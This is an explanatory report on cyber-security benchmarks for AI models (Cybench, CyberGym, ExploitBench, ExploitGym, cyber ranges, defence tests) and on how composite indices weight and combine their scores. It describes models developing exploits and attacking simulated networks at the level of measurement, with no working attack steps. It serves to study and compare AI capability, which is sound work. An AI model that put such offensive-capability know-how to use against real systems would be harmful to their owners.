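# Combining cyber benchmarks into a single measure of AI cyber capability

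## What cyber benchmarks test and how they are scored

A cyber benchmark is a fixed set of computer-security tasks that an AI model attempts under stated conditions, with a rule for scoring the results. Universities, governments, security companies and AI developers have built dozens of them, because the skills that let a model find and fix weaknesses in software also let it attack other people's systems. Each benchmark covers a small part of that work, so several organisations combine scores from many benchmarks into a composite index, which gives each model a single number. The benchmarks in an index are called its component benchmarks.

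In spring 2026, anyone asking which of two leading models had the stronger cyber skills had a dozen figures and no rule for combining them, which is the problem behind these indices. In April, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in cyber skills. Some observers replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did just as well on a range of tests. The public evidence, collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was mixed. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave both models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Under the same conditions, Mythos Preview used 18 of them to run arbitrary code, and GPT-5.5 used none. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counted 157 successes out of 898 for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12 on flaws in the Linux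 kernel, the core of that operating system. On several other tests, both models scored so close to the maximum that the gap meant little. Some of the published scores were also for an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview with the same name.

### The main kinds of test

In almost all of these tests, the model works as an agent, which means it can issue a command, read the result and try again. The software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and working loop is called a scaffold, or a harness in some sources. Testers limit how long each attempt can run. Some set a token budget, which is the maximum amount of text the model may process in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Others limit the number of rounds or hours.

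A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained security puzzle that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 of these tasks from four competitions, covering cryptography, web security, forensics and three other categories. It measures difficulty by how long the first human team in the competition took to solve each task, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. A program compares the submitted string with the flag and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The drawback of the format is that each puzzle is designed to have a solution, typically one that exercises a single skill.

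*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,507 real flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects and that the maintainers have since repaired. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, often several hundred thousand lines, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt counts if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. This tests whether the agent can reproduce a known flaw, which is easier than finding one in the first place (vulnerability discovery). Without the descriptions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 flaws from 139 projects and covers discovery, reproduction and repair.

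Exploit development means turning a known weakness into unauthorised behaviour of the software, which takes much more than making it crash. Two benchmarks from May 2026 grade it in opposite ways. ExploitBench divides the process into 16 milestones in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the fault, gaining limited control of memory inside the engine's protective sandbox, gaining control of memory outside it, and taking over execution. Lee and Brumley object to a single pass mark because it hides where models stop. In their results, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 would tie at 0 of 41 flaws if only running arbitrary code counted, but Opus 4.7 reached the middle tier on 12 and Haiku 4.5 on none.

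ExploitGym is broader and gives no partial credit. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the same JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent is given an input that triggers the flaw and must turn this into unauthorised code execution, which it proves by retrieving a protected flag. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and rejects successes that relied on a different flaw. Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences for their main ExploitGym results, whereas Lee and Brumley left them on, so the two tests pose rather different problems despite being closely related.

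A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must complete a chain of attack steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses one called "The Last Ones". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) describes it as a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten attempts at it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers deliberately built in. CAISI therefore treats a completed run as evidence of what a model can do against small, weakly defended networks.

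Tests of defensive work are scarcer. Of the fifteen or so benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent published reports on attack techniques and logs from staged attacks, and the agent has to write a rule that would detect the attack. The score is a reward between 0 and 1, with 65% based on the quality of the finished rule and 35% on intermediate steps, such as picking the right report and logs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, at 0.637, but this does not mean that 64% of its rules worked.

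### Units, attempts and limits

The table below sets out the terms behind the published results. Those for The Last Ones come from the joint UK and US assessment.

| Benchmark | Unit of score | Tasks | Attempts per task | Token budget or other limit | Who runs it | Tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solved or not | 40 | 1, or best of 3 | 6,000 tokens in, 2,000 out; 15 rounds | Stanford team; public leaderboard | Yes |
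| CyberGym | Reproduced or not | 1,507 | 1 | 100 rounds | Berkeley team; AI developers | Yes |
| ExploitBench | Milestones reached, out of 16 | 41 | 3, combined | 300 rounds, no token limit | Carnegie Mellon team; UK AISI and CAISI | Yes |
| ExploitGym | Solved or not | 898 | 1 | 2 hours | Academic team with AI developers | Source flaws are public |
| The Last Ones | Steps reached, out of 32 | 1 | 10, averaged | 100 million tokens | UK AISI and CAISI | No |
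| CTI-REALM | Reward from 0 to 1 | 50 | 1 | 70 messages | Microsoft | Source reports are public |

Differences in the attempts column can mislead readers the most. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single try. OpenAI reports pass@16 on its 15 internal cyber ranges, and Epoch AI uses Anthropic's pass@8 results on 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). If a model solves a task one time in five and its tries are independent, its expected score on that task is 0.20 at pass@1 and 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.97, at pass@16.

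The unit of score can change the ranking even when the tasks and models stay the same. Zhang and colleagues scored their Cybench runs in three ways, and a different model came first each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most whole tasks without hints (17.5%). GPT-4o captured the most flags when tasks were broken into intermediate questions (also 17.5%). OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of those questions (46.8%), but solved only 10% of the tasks without hints. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page republishes the results on a partial-credit scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet again ranks first, at 0.257. These models are long out of date, but rankings can change in the same way on any benchmark with more than one scoring rule.

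Even where the ranking stays the same, the margin can change a good deal within a single benchmark. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a lead of 8%. After the judge excluded wins through unintended flaws, the counts were 157 and 120, a lead of 31%. Wang and colleagues then reran the successful cases with standard defences on, and the totals across the three kinds of software fell to 45 for Mythos Preview and 21 for GPT-5.5, a more than twofold difference.

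Results from ranges have the same ambiguity. Kimi K3 completed 53% of the steps in The Last Ones on average and the whole attack in 10% of its attempts, and either number could be its score in an index. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and uses five attempts. For its suite of narrower tasks, UK AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert, so it can state a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. An index may be unable to use a result that is reported in a different unit. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's index uses the average number of steps completed, and it had to leave this result out because UK AISI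 had not published that average.

Outsiders can rerun a public test but have to trust the reported results of an internal one. For example, Epoch AI could confirm few details of a web-attack benchmark from the security company XBOW and read its scores off a chart. However, a model may have seen the answers to public tasks in its training data. CyberGym checked for this by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff, and found no statistically significant difference for the four models it examined.

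### Why anyone wants a single number

Models are rarely tested on the same set of benchmarks. Epoch AI had to compile its data from leaderboards, charts and system cards (the reports that developers publish with a new model), and different models are missing different results. CAISI based its overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone, while its estimates for other models drew on more tasks and more areas of security. It could still put Kimi K3 on the same chart, with a wider margin of error. The main attraction of a common scale is that it allows such comparisons, but they assume that the tests have enough in common for one to stand in for another.

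Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that top models score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench, and without hints none could solve a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. According to *The AI Security Landscape* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first model to complete all 40 tasks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said that its agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so he has a commercial interest in calling such benchmarks useless, but the Cybench results show the same trend. Once a benchmark saturates, it can no longer track the progress of top models. An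 index that combines benchmarks can continue to do so, provided that enough models have scores on both the old tests and the new.

Some readers will not study a table of 16 milestones. Axios describes policymakers and corporate security teams who need a clear way to predict what a model can do and whether they can deploy it safely. UK AISI says one of the current questions for policymakers and defenders is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the leading closed models. Measuring that gap requires a single scale, which a dozen separate scores do not provide.

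Four organisations have published a single measure of cyber capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a statistical model to infer its Cyber ECI (named after its general Epoch Capabilities Index) from its collection of benchmarks. CAISI also uses a statistical model to infer an aggregate score from public and private benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a Cyber Index. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, runs its own tests for its Cyber Weapon Index, which is the plain average of one score for finding flaws in compiled software and another for progress through a simulated intrusion.

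## Whether cyber capability is one quantity or several

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers claim it measures. Refusals can make a benchmark score a poor measure of capability. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 39 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, three times each. The model refused 106 of the 117 attempts, and its success rate was 9.4%. The researchers ran the tasks again after OpenAI had verified their account, and the success rate was 87.2%. They caution that other conditions may have changed between the two runs, but the low score mainly reflected OpenAI's access rules rather than weakness at security puzzles.

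Scores can also be too high. The same researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on BOTS v1, a public exercise from the software company Splunk in which an analyst searches logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. The model earned 93.9% of the points. When the researchers took away the logs and all other tools, it still earned 50.0%, which suggests it had seen some of the answers in training.

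A tester can correct faults like these by getting full access to the model or using fresh logs. A further problem for a composite index is that it is unclear whether "cyber capability" is a single quantity.

### Common causes and summaries

Pupils who do well in algebra usually do well in geometry, and a natural explanation is that a single mathematical ability contributes to both marks. An index based on this idea treats each score as an imperfect indicator of a hidden common cause. A consumer price index doesn't assume a common cause. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, weight each item by what households spend on it, and add up the cost. The index is still valid if rent rises while bread gets cheaper, because it only summarizes what the basket costs.

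If a common cause explains the scores, the data must meet strict conditions. In the simplest version of this idea, a model's score on a test equals the model's ability multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. If all the quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Across many models, all the scores should rise and fall together, and the remainders should show no pattern once the analyst subtracts the part due to ability. If the data meet these conditions, dropping a test makes the index less precise but does not change what it measures.

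A summary index doesn't require its components to correlate. Its makers have to justify the components and their weights by the purpose of the index, and dropping a component changes what the index measures. In practice, though, correlation affects how much the weights matter. Almost any weights give the same ranking when the components are strongly correlated, but the choice of weights can change which model comes first when they aren't.

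Booz Allen's average of two scores is a summary in this sense. The statistical model behind the Cyber ECI assumes a single latent ability, so it depends on cyber scores behaving as the common-cause idea predicts.

### The case for a single cyber ability

The argument that they do behave this way has three premises:

1. Models that do well on one cyber test tend to do well on the others.
2. They do so because the tests draw on a shared skill.
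3. This skill is distinct from general ability at coding and reasoning.

Without the last premise, a composite index might still measure a single thing, but that thing would be general ability, observed through security tasks.

The best evidence that scores correlate comes from outside cybersecurity. Factor analysis looks for the smallest number of hidden quantities that can reproduce the correlations among a set of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks, and cites 66% from a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. It also found almost no correlation (0.04)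 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. All three analyses used general benchmarks, so they make a common factor in cyber scores plausible but don't test for one.

Kassianik and colleagues ran the same models on Cybench (attack) and BOTS v1 (defence), which allows a rough check for cyber itself. Across 15 models, using the later runs for the GPT-5.6 family and leaving out Claude Fable 5, which refused every Cybench attempt, the scores correlate at about 0.66. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Among the ten models that did best on Cybench, the correlation drops to about 0.36, which is compatible with no relation. Some drop is normal when models are closer in ability. But the comparisons people argue about are nearly always between top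 models, and among those a strong score on one test is a poor guide to the score on the other.

Test scores may also correlate for reasons other than a shared skill. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both rise with age. Similarly, newer and larger AI models are better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis that found three factors in general benchmarks. The largest factor, called comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Overlap among many small skills could also make scores correlate. If one test needs scripting, patience and knowledge of networks, and another needs scripting, patience and cryptography, their scores will correlate even if no single cyber ability underlies both.

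Test conditions can also hide a real relation. The correlation between Cybench and BOTS scores falls from 0.66 to 0.19 if the calculation uses the GPT-5.6 runs from before verification and counts Fable 5's refusals as zeros. The models' skills are the same in both calculations. Unequal spending limits add more noise. DeepSeek v4 Pro had a limit of $0.75 per Cybench attempt, while most of the other models had $2.10.

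Factor analysts disagree about whether even general benchmarks measure one ability or several, though they have far more data on these than on cyber benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and one general factor. They also tried to divide the tests in a public leaderboard among separate capabilities, but no division fitted the data acceptably. Another analysis found three factors, but these were themselves correlated, with comprehension at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two. Analysts can describe data like these as one broad ability or as several related ones, and the choice depends partly on which models and tests they include.

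The weakest premise is that the shared skill is distinct from general ability. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of AI models, says in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* that coding and cyber skills are probably highly correlated. But its classification covers only skills unique to security, partly because Irregular sees no clear place to stop once coding is included. The classification also leaves out planning and reasoning, although Irregular acknowledges that weakness in these often holds models back in cyber tasks. That is a reasonable way to design tests, but scores on those tests still depend on the skills left out.

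An analyst could check the premise by calculating whether cyber tests still correlate after holding general ability constant. Suppose two cyber tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with a general index. The remaining correlation is (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.17, so general ability would explain most of the correlation between the tests. If each test correlated at only 0.5 with the general index, the remaining correlation would be 0.6, and the case for a separate cyber skill would be much stronger. None of the factor analyses above includes this calculation for cyber tests.

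Some researchers cite uneven results as evidence that cyber skills are separate. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports success rates of about 70% on questions about security knowledge, but 20–40% in contests where agents attack an opponent's systems while defending their own, and 22% on tasks involving robots. It concludes that knowing about security does not imply being able to practise it. That may well be right, but the gap in averages doesn't prove it. Students score lower on a hard algebra exam than on an easy one, even when both test the same ability. The evidence would be stronger if the models that lead on knowledge questions fell behind other models in the contests.

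A clear result from factor analysis would not settle whether an index is useful. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares structural tests of validity, which examine how scores relate to one another, with predictive tests, which examine what the scores predict. It finds that the two kinds of test give conflicting results for economic benchmarks. Cyber scores might likewise share a single real factor that predicts little.

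On this evidence, cyber scores tend to rise together, but the reason is unknown, and general ability may be a large part of it. It is therefore safer to read a composite cyber index as a summary of the tests it includes, which means that what it leaves out matters a great deal.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found that the version Anthropic gave to partner companies was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on the Cyber ECI, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the component benchmarks test exploit development, so Epoch AI treats the jump as evidence about that skill. It could not make a similar estimate for vulnerability discovery because, as of June 2026, it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

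The nearest substitute it could name was an internal Anthropic test in which a model must find flaws in open-source software and then develop exploits for them. The lowest level of success is a crash, which Mythos 5 caused in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Two components of the Cyber ECI also require some discovery. In Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, the model must find and exploit a flaw in a smart contract. In OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, a test on web applications, the model receives neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. When a model fails at one of these tasks, the score doesn't show whether it missed the flaw or found it but couldn't exploit it. SCONE-Bench also can no longer separate the leading models, since Mythos Preview exploited every contract.

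How serious this gap is depends on whether the index measures a common cause or summarizes separate skills. If a common cause produces skill in both discovery and exploitation, exploit tests can substitute for the missing discovery tests, and the index only loses some precision. If the index is a summary, it contains almost no information about discovery, one of the two skills an attacker needs, so a high value is not evidence of strength in that skill.

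Some evidence suggests that discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits are separate skills. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found. If so, fairly weak models may be able to discover flaws, while only a few of the strongest can reliably develop exploits. But AISLE's claim is about recognising known flaws, not searching a large project for unknown ones. Irregular also lists discovery and exploit development as separate skills, and in April 2025 it added another for spotting known flaws in running systems. It bases this division on specialists' judgement and offers no statistics to support it.

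Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them also reinforce each other. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why companies using Mythos Preview reported few false alarms. The number of flaws reported in real software rose after the model's release, but spending on the search rose too, so the count doesn't isolate the model's skill at finding flaws.

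Even with perfect tests of finding and exploiting flaws, an average would be an odd way to combine the two skills. An attacker who starts without a known flaw has to find one and then exploit it. Suppose one model finds a usable flaw 90% of the time and can exploit 10% of what it finds, while another succeeds 50% of the time at each stage. Both average 50%, but if success at one stage is independent of success at the other, the first model completes the whole attack 9% of the time and the second 25%. For an attacker who already has a list of unpatched flaws, only the exploit rate matters, and the second model can exploit five times as many of them.

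### Attack and defence

Defensive work differs even more from the tasks that dominate these indices. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that defensive work also has fewer benchmarks. Public discussion has relied heavily on one of them, the Cyber Defense Benchmark. The security company Simbian released it in April 2026 and announced that all 11 models it had tested had failed.

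*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), the research paper behind the announcement, covers five of the models. The models were tested on 26 simulated campaigns, which the benchmark builds from recordings of 106 real attack procedures with the times shifted and the names disguised. In each campaign, an agent must search a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows event log entries and report the exact time of every malicious event. To pass, a model must find at least half of the malicious events for every tactic, or type of step in an attack, such as collecting data. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached the required level on 5 of 13 tactics. The other four models didn't reach it on any.

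Simbian's press release gives a much higher figure for the same model, 46% of attack evidence per tactic. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports both numbers for the 11-model test, with a coverage score of 0.46 and 4.49% of the malicious events found. Both can be true if the coverage score counts each tactic equally, however many log entries it produces. An agent that finds 9 of 10 events for one tactic and 36 of 990 for another averages 47% per tactic but finds 4.5% of all events. The two measures are easy to confuse. The Indian Express quotes Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, as saying the model found 44 or 45 flags out of 100, which fits the coverage score and not the share of events.

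The low overall rate probably makes the models look worse than they were. Each agent could make 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA, and saw only 10 entries at a time, according to the Indian Express, so it could view about 500 entries in a campaign. The newspaper also reports that Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious events on average and reported 113 of them. If 113 events are about 4.5% of the total, there were roughly 2,500 to find, and an agent that reported only what it had seen could not have found much more than 20% of them. Within those limits, the main weakness was still the search, since the malicious events Opus 4.6 saw made up only about a third of the 500 or so entries it could have viewed. Some models also treated the task as finished and stopped before they had used all their queries.

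In *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026), Opus 4.6's results ranged from 63% on its best tactic to 25% on the one that covers collecting data. According to Black Hat MEA, Opus 4.6 cost an average of $17.98 per run, compared with $0.19 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% of events, and Opus 4.6 found about three times as many for nearly a hundred times the price.

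Simbian sells AI agents for defence, and in its press release it attributes the failures to the lack of a sophisticated harness, which is close to what its own product provides. It claims 95% accuracy in customers' systems when it uses some of these techniques. The release contains no test of that claim on the benchmark, and the full benchmark and run records are available only on request. The results are useful evidence about models with a simple scaffold and a tight query limit, but they give no direct evidence that Simbian's product would do better.

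Models do better on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, but its task is easier because the agents know which attack technique they have to detect. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed the published reports and related tools, the scores of the five best models fell by 0.08 to 0.15. Results also depended heavily on the setting. The average across all 16 model configurations was 0.585 on Linux attacks, many of which consisted of a single step, and 0.282 on cloud attacks, where agents had to connect events from several logs.

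| Defence test | What the agent starts with | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOTS v1 | Logs and specific questions about the attack | 93.9% of points | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| CTI-REALM | Logs, reports and a technique to detect | 0.637 reward | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Logs, with no questions to guide the search | 46% coverage; 4.49% of events | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The tests use different units and models, so the table can't show how much harder one test is than another. It does show that "defence" covers tasks with very different demands, and that a defence score would need as much explanation as a cyber score. The rankings are more consistent than the score levels, since Opus 4.6 came first on both tests that included it.

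Some evidence suggests that attack and defence improve together. Microsoft (2026) ran an early version of Mythos Preview on CTI-REALM and reported substantial improvements over earlier models, though this version was weaker than the one behind the jump in exploit development. Other results suggest that attack and defence respond differently to resources. Kassianik and colleagues found that raising the spending limit per attempt from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted Opus 4.8 by 18.8 percentage points on Cybench and by 2.6 on BOTS v1. They argue from this and similar results that attack benefits more from extra computation, while defence depends more on choosing the right searches. GPT-5.5 was an exception in their data, gaining 6.9 points on BOTS v1 and 2.6 on Cybench.

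### A sum, two scores or a ratio

Much security work helps both attackers and defenders. Finding a flaw in a company's software can help the company repair it or an attacker exploit it. Someone can use an exploit to break into a system or to convince a busy maintainer that a repair is urgent. A score for finding flaws therefore partly measures defence, and adding it to a separate defence total would count the same skill twice. Searching logs for an intruder is much more clearly defensive, although an attacker could use knowledge of how defenders search to avoid them.

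Attack and defence have different consequences even where the skills overlap. Unlike a model that is strong only at attack, one that is strong at both gives defenders some means of responding to what it gives attackers. The scores from Kassianik and colleagues show how three ways of reporting the results affect this difference.

| Model | Attack (Cybench, %) | Defence (BOTS v1, %) | Sum | Attack ÷ defence |
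|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 175.1 | 1.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 173.4 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2 | 93.9 | 170.1 | 0.81 |
| MiniMax M3 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 143.7 | 1.14 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 25.6 | 38.4 | 64.0 | 0.67 |

The sum puts the top three models within 5 points of one another out of a possible 200, although GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 18 points in attack and trails it by 13 in defence. A rise in the sum could be good or bad news for defenders. The sum is a fair measure of a model's general usefulness to a buyer who needs both kinds of security work and values a point on each test equally. It makes little sense as a measure of danger, because a model's score would rise when it got better at catching intruders.

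A ratio between attack and defence scores shows the balance between them but not how high either score is. GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 have almost the same ratio, though GPT-5.5 is well ahead at both kinds of work. GLM 4.7 Flash looks like the most defensive model in the table because it is weak at defence and even weaker at attack. The ratio also depends on the unit. If the defence score for Opus 4.6 came from Simbian's results, its ratio would be about ten times higher with the share of events than with the coverage score. On a scale with an arbitrary zero point, the ratio would have no fixed meaning, because adding 100 to every score would change it even though the models were the same.

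Both methods also assume that strength in defence offsets strength in attack. Whether it does depends on who has access to the model, how quickly defenders adopt it and whether they can repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The scores measure none of these factors. Defensive skills such as reading logs are also irrelevant to an attacker who is choosing a model.

Separate scores for attack and defence avoid these problems and are the better choice when the question is about risk. However, they don't give a complete ranking, since neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.8 is ahead on both. Attack and defence scores have a correlation of 0.66, so one accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the other. If they were almost perfectly correlated, a single score would be enough.

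## Averages with chosen weights

The simplest way to turn several benchmark scores into one number is a weighted average. Whoever builds one has to decide how to bring scores in different units to a common range, how much weight to give each component, and how to combine the results. In Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a statistical fit determines how much each benchmark counts. When people choose the weights themselves, the standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote it for people who rank countries, but nearly all of the advice applies to AI models too.

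### Range, weights and rule

A score of 9 milestones on ExploitBench and a reward of 0.6 on CTI-REALM are in different units, so adding them makes no sense. Normalisation converts such scores to a common scale. The min-max method sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, using (x − min) / (max − min). Standardisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives extreme results more effect on the index. Ranking keeps the order of the models but discards the distances between them. Another method divides each score by a reference value, such as the leader's score. If every benchmark already reports the share of tasks solved, an index maker can use the scores unchanged, but solving half the tasks on a hard benchmark then counts the same as solving half on an easy one.

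Suppose two models take three tests, each scored from 0 to 1. Model A scores 0.80 on exploit development, 0.70 on a cyber range and 0.20 on detecting intrusions. Model B scores 0.55, 0.50 and 0.60. Lopsided results like A's are plausible. Simbian's chief executive says in *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* (The Indian Express) that the models his company tested were better than most humans at attack but really struggled at defence. The table shows five ways to combine the scores.

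| Method | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ordinary average | 0.567 | 0.550 | A |
| Detection counted twice | 0.475 | 0.563 | B |
| Equal weights, geometric mean | 0.482 | 0.548 | B |
| Min-max, then equal weights | 0.608 | 0.688 | B |
| The same, after a new model joins | 0.583 | 0.563 | A |

A leads under equal weights, but a small change in the weights can reverse the order. If detection has weight w and the other two tests share the rest equally, A scores 0.75(1 − w) + 0.20w and B scores 0.525(1 − w) + 0.60w. The two scores are equal at w = 0.36, so raising detection's weight from a third to 37% puts B ahead.

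The OECD regards all weights as value judgements, including those that come from a statistical method. Most composite indicators use equal weights, which can hide a lack of evidence for any particular set of weights. Another option is to have each expert divide a budget of points among the components, which works for up to 10 or 12 components. The OECD took advice from a group of experts on the weights for its own index of fiscal advocacy. The most reliable data can also be given more weight, but this favours whatever is easy to measure, which in cyber would probably be self-contained puzzles rather than simulated networks.

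The weights in an average set how many points on one test make up for a point lost on another. If someone gives detection twice the weight of exploit development because they think it matters twice as much, a one-point gain in detection offsets a two-point loss in exploit development. Whether that ratio reflects the relative importance of the two skills depends on how hard it is to gain a point on each test.

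The geometric mean in the third row is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so proportional changes matter instead of absolute ones. If A gains 0.10 on either exploits or detection, its ordinary average rises by 0.033. Its geometric mean rises by 0.019 for the gain in exploits (from 0.80 to 0.90) but by 0.070 for the gain in detection (from 0.20 to 0.30), which is proportionally much larger. A strength therefore offsets a weakness less than in an ordinary average, which is why B comes out ahead. The drawback is that a zero on any test makes the whole score zero.

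If a strength should not make up for a weakness at all, the OECD suggests comparing the models test by test and keeping only their order, rather than using either kind of mean. In the example, A ranks first under equal weights because it wins two of the three tests, even though it loses the third by a wide margin. If detection has half the weight, the models tie. This method makes the weights true measures of importance, but it ignores how large each lead is.

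The last two rows show the effect of normalisation. Suppose the scores of all the models tested range from 0.10 to 0.90 on exploits and on the cyber range, but only from 0.10 to 0.60 on detection. The min-max method stretches the narrower range, so a raw point of detection counts for 1.6 times as much as a raw point on the other tests. This is equivalent to giving detection 44% of the weight on the raw scores, above the 36% at which B overtakes A. If a new model then scores 0.90 on detection, all three ranges are the same width and A is ahead again. The order of A and B has changed twice, although their raw scores have stayed the same. An index that uses fixed scales, such as the share of tasks solved, avoids this problem.

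### Stated weight and actual influence

A component with a large weight may still have little effect on the ranking. If every model scores between 0.78 and 0.82 on a test, that test can hardly change any model's rank, even if it counts for half of the total. One way to measure a component's influence is to multiply its weight by its covariance with the total (how much the two vary together) and divide by the variance of the total. These shares add up to 1 across the components.

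The cloud-security company Wiz publishes a ranking in which stated weight and influence differ greatly. At launch, Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* described 257 challenges in five areas of attack: discovering unknown flaws, detecting known ones in code, and breaking into web applications, cloud systems and APIs (interfaces programs use to exchange data). Each model had three attempts at each challenge, with no time limit, and its best attempt counted.

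The current version, Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, has 327 challenges in four categories and ranks models by their success rate on a single attempt, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The overall score is the plain average of the four category scores, so each category has a weight of 25%. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon held the first two places, with 77.2% and 77.0% in two scaffolds. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, also from Google, was third with 74.9%, and Claude Opus 5 followed with 71.2%. Programs score the answers by checking for exact flags or strings, which leaves little room for favouritism in the marking, although Wiz still chooses the tasks.

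Wiz gives category scores for 57 pairings of a model with a scaffold, so each category's influence on the overall score can be calculated. API security and the web puzzles both have a stated weight of 25%, but API security accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the overall score and the web puzzles for about 32%. The standard deviation is 5 points on API security, where nearly all pairings score between 68% and 87%, and 16 points on the web puzzles, where scores range from 30% to 91%. Because API security scores vary so little, a model that is unusually good at attacking APIs gains little from it in this ranking.

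Wiz also chose to give each category, rather than each challenge, the same weight. The code category has 221 challenges and the cloud category has 23, so one cloud challenge counts almost ten times as much as one code challenge. Weighting all 327 challenges equally would give code 68% of the weight.

If each challenge counted equally, the top three pairings would keep their places, but Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold would drop from joint fourth to ninth. Changes lower down would be larger. The pairing in 29th place has an overall score of 59.7% and solves 17.0% of the code challenges, while the one in 37th place has an overall score of 57.0% and solves 46.6% of them. With equal weight for each challenge, the 29th-place pairing would score 36% and the 37th-place pairing 53%.

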